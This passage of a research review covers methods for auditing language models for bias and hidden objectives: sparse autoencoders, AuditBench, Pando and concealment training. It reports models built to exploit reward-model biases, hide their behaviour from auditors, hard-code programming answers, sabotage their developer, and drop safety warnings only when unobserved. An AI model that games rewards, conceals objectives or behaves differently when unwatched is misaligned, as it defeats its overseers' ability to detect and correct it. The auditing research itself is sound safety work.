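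Some of these effects may be predictable. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured whether each feature changed the output consistently across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. Simple statistics collected beforehand, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, helped predict both. An auditor with several candidate features could use these statistics to choose ones likely to act consistently and disturb fewer other features. The predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models in the race experiments.

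Repairing one bias can also amplify another, a risk that Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge they didn't address. After suppressing the insurance features, an auditor should repeat the group comparisons for race, age, sex and disability. The auditor should also report a control that removes the same number of random features, or a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance to the model can change some answers.

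The hospital also needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations of models. After such a reversal, a correction fitted to the old model could increase the new model's bias.

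## Lessons for finding hidden objectives in general-purpose models

The readmission model's scores can depend on insurance status even though no input records it. Similarly, a chatbot's answers can depend on something that does not appear in its instructions, the user's question or its own explanations. A hidden objective is an unstated goal, acquired in training, that shapes answers on many unrelated subjects.

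Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to savoury recipes, ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending films, and writes that July has "31.0" days. These quirks could share a cause. During training, a program called a reward model often scores answers in place of human raters. If it wrongly gives higher scores to answers with chocolate, film recommendations and needless decimals, the chatbot could learn the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, while users would see only the quirks.

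### The 2025 auditing game

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers built a model with this objective and challenged four teams to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, then on answers that exploited these biases. They used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and to discourage the model from revealing it. They left five biases out of the training that followed the documents. If the model exploits those five as well, it has learned something more general than the specific biases it practiced exploiting.

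Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques used in the game. The researchers had included the invented documents in the dictionary's training data, which made the dictionary more likely to contain a relevant feature.

Indirect questioning also produced clues. When the researchers had the model complete a passage about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 1.2% when they had it write the user's next message. An auditor who draws 20 samples has a 91% chance of seeing at least one clue at the first rate and a 21% chance at the second.

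Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, but an outside auditor might not have the training data. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

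In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and trained it further to resist questions that might reveal its objective. Both indirect techniques then failed almost completely. The researchers next tried a public dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active when the model recommended films, wrote needless decimals or urged users to vote, and also on the documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had linked the habits to a common cause. In the original Llama, however, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who did not already know the objective could easily have ignored it, and the researchers did not run a blind test.

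### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools across many models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training recipes. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it.

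Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour. They report that the stronger of two methods cut the disclosure rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. The table gives average success rates.

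| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

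The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. Without the helper, the agent used the same techniques poorly, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available.

Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. In document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

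The features did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a list of active features, several of them about AI governance. But two of the techniques with a helper model each succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The features pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

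### Features that describe the input but not the decision

In a fairness audit, a probe can recover race from a model even when the model does not use race. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same problem arises with hidden decision rules. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each on a different rule. For example, a model might read ten facts about a car but use only two of them to decide whether to buy it.

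The researchers knew each rule, so they could check whether a tool's scores separated the facts that mattered from the rest. Scores from gradient methods, which resemble the effect estimates described earlier, separated them with an AUC above 0.79. Scores from dictionary features had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. The dictionaries came from the original Gemma model, so they may have lacked features for the new rules.

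Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar gap in behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the parameter names in a short function, randomNum(max, min), led Gemma 3 27B to misread it. The model misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to dictionary features, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations), or a natural language autoencoder (which describes them in English). The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

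This result supports using features to suggest a cause and then testing that cause with an intervention. It is not evidence against ablation or patching, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because both come close to running the edit itself.

### Explanations that omit or misstate the cause

The steered clinical models described earlier never mentioned race in their explanations. Pando measures how much a model's explanations help or mislead an auditor. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their decision rule truthfully, some to cite facts that played no part in it, and some to give no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and predicted others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

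| Information in addition to ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Dictionary features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true and made results slightly worse when it was false. The gradient method helped in all three settings.

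The researchers also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures what the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. Internal tools therefore have the most to offer when the explanation is missing or false.

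Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) connect this work to fairness in *How to train your model organism*. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They trained only on the final answers, so the models' written reasoning could mention the bias or omit it. An AI auditor then investigated 163 models, starting with ten biased answers from each.

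The more often a model's reasoning openly used the bias, the better the auditor did without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). An audit that relies on written reasoning is therefore least effective when the reasoning doesn't reveal the bias, which is when an audit is most needed. Dictionary features and two other internal tools improved the results for race, the easiest bias to find overall. For age, the hardest, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

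### What planted answers can measure

In the auditing games, researchers plant hidden behaviours in models to check what a method can detect, as the glaucoma study did with planted overlaps. But a method's success also depends on how they planted the behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models the same quirk, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about the military. Nearly all the models given the same quirk showed it at similar rates, but interpretability tools were much better at detecting it in some than in others. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were blended into a model's original training data than when they were added afterwards, and generally harder still when the model had learned them from another model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave so little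 valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find because brief extra training tends to leave a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. An auditor can look for such concepts, such as submarines in an answer about gardening. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so there was no unrelated concept to find.

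A test of sensitivity also needs harmless models, to measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human auditor and an AI agent examine five models together, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour.

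### Cheap baselines

Comparisons with random dictionaries showed that a search for race features can look successful by chance. Audits for hidden objectives need equally simple comparisons. In AuditBench, the important comparison was with ordinary chat, which beat several specialised tools.

Pando includes a program that checks many possible decision rules against the ten examples, keeps those that fit, and predicts by majority vote. It doesn't use activations or explanations. It predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of decisions correctly in the three settings, beating the agent with dictionary features in all of them. When the explanations were false, it almost matched the best gradient method. However, the program has the form of the rules built in, and an auditor of a real chatbot would not know that form.

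Another simple baseline is to ask a capable model to guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had produced possible explanations for a model's odd behaviour. Claude Opus could guess every cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, auditors should credit a tool with a discovery only if they would not have thought of the explanation without it.

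### Finding a feature without gaining control

Suppressing race features barely changed the models' answers about real patients. Steering towards a chosen concept has also been disappointing. Peng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues tried to make a model bring up a given concept by amplifying the feature that best predicted it. Asking the model to include the concept worked better, as did fine-tuning.

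A correct description of an activation can also give only partial control over the model's output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment in which Claude was writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the description of its activations indicated that the second line would end in "rabbit". Researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activation vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The second line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

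Successful steering does not establish what a feature represents either. In another experiment, researchers raised and lowered what they took to be the model's belief that it was being tested, and the measure of that belief changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a feature for artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, because tests tend to look artificial. The researchers may therefore have steered a proxy for that belief.

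### Where the analogy breaks

An auditor looking for race or insurance status knows which attribute to look for and often has its value for each patient. Most of the methods described earlier need those values, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no equivalent labels. In AuditBench, the agent received the strongest features from 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in rare situations might not show up in any of them.

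Dictionaries should also be best suited to finding hidden objectives, since Peng and colleagues recommend them for finding concepts nobody has named. The weak results in AuditBench are therefore stronger evidence against that argument than poor scores at detecting known concepts. They are not decisive, because an agent that used the features better might have found more.

A newer method needs less advance knowledge. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November, start from examples that blatantly show a suspected behaviour. They briefly train the model on these examples while changing only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it everywhere more easily. The score is

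$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after changing a share } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour after changing all of them}}$$

Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes falsely reports having run code. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to provoke, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, although the researchers had chosen ones that showed their behaviour clearly. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. The researchers have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

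A proxy usually arises from correlations in the data, which balancing or matching can remove, but a general objective need not depend on any one correlation. The model in the auditing game exploited whichever bias fitted the question, so balancing the data between recipes with and without chocolate would have left the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

The readmission model also gives the same record the same score whether or not anyone is auditing it, but a language model can respond to signs of oversight. Kane and colleagues trained one to leave out safety warnings only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour failed to distinguish this model from a harmless control, so a model that shows no problem in testing may still show one in use.

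Proxies have more in common with the randomNum error, where a cue in the input misled the model. For such failures, an auditor can edit the suspected cue and compare the outputs, as in a fairness audit. To establish a hidden objective, the auditor also has to show that one cause connects behaviours that look unrelated. One way to do this is to use the suspected objective to predict behaviour that the model was not directly trained to show, then check the prediction. In the auditing game, the five biases left out of that training allow such a test.
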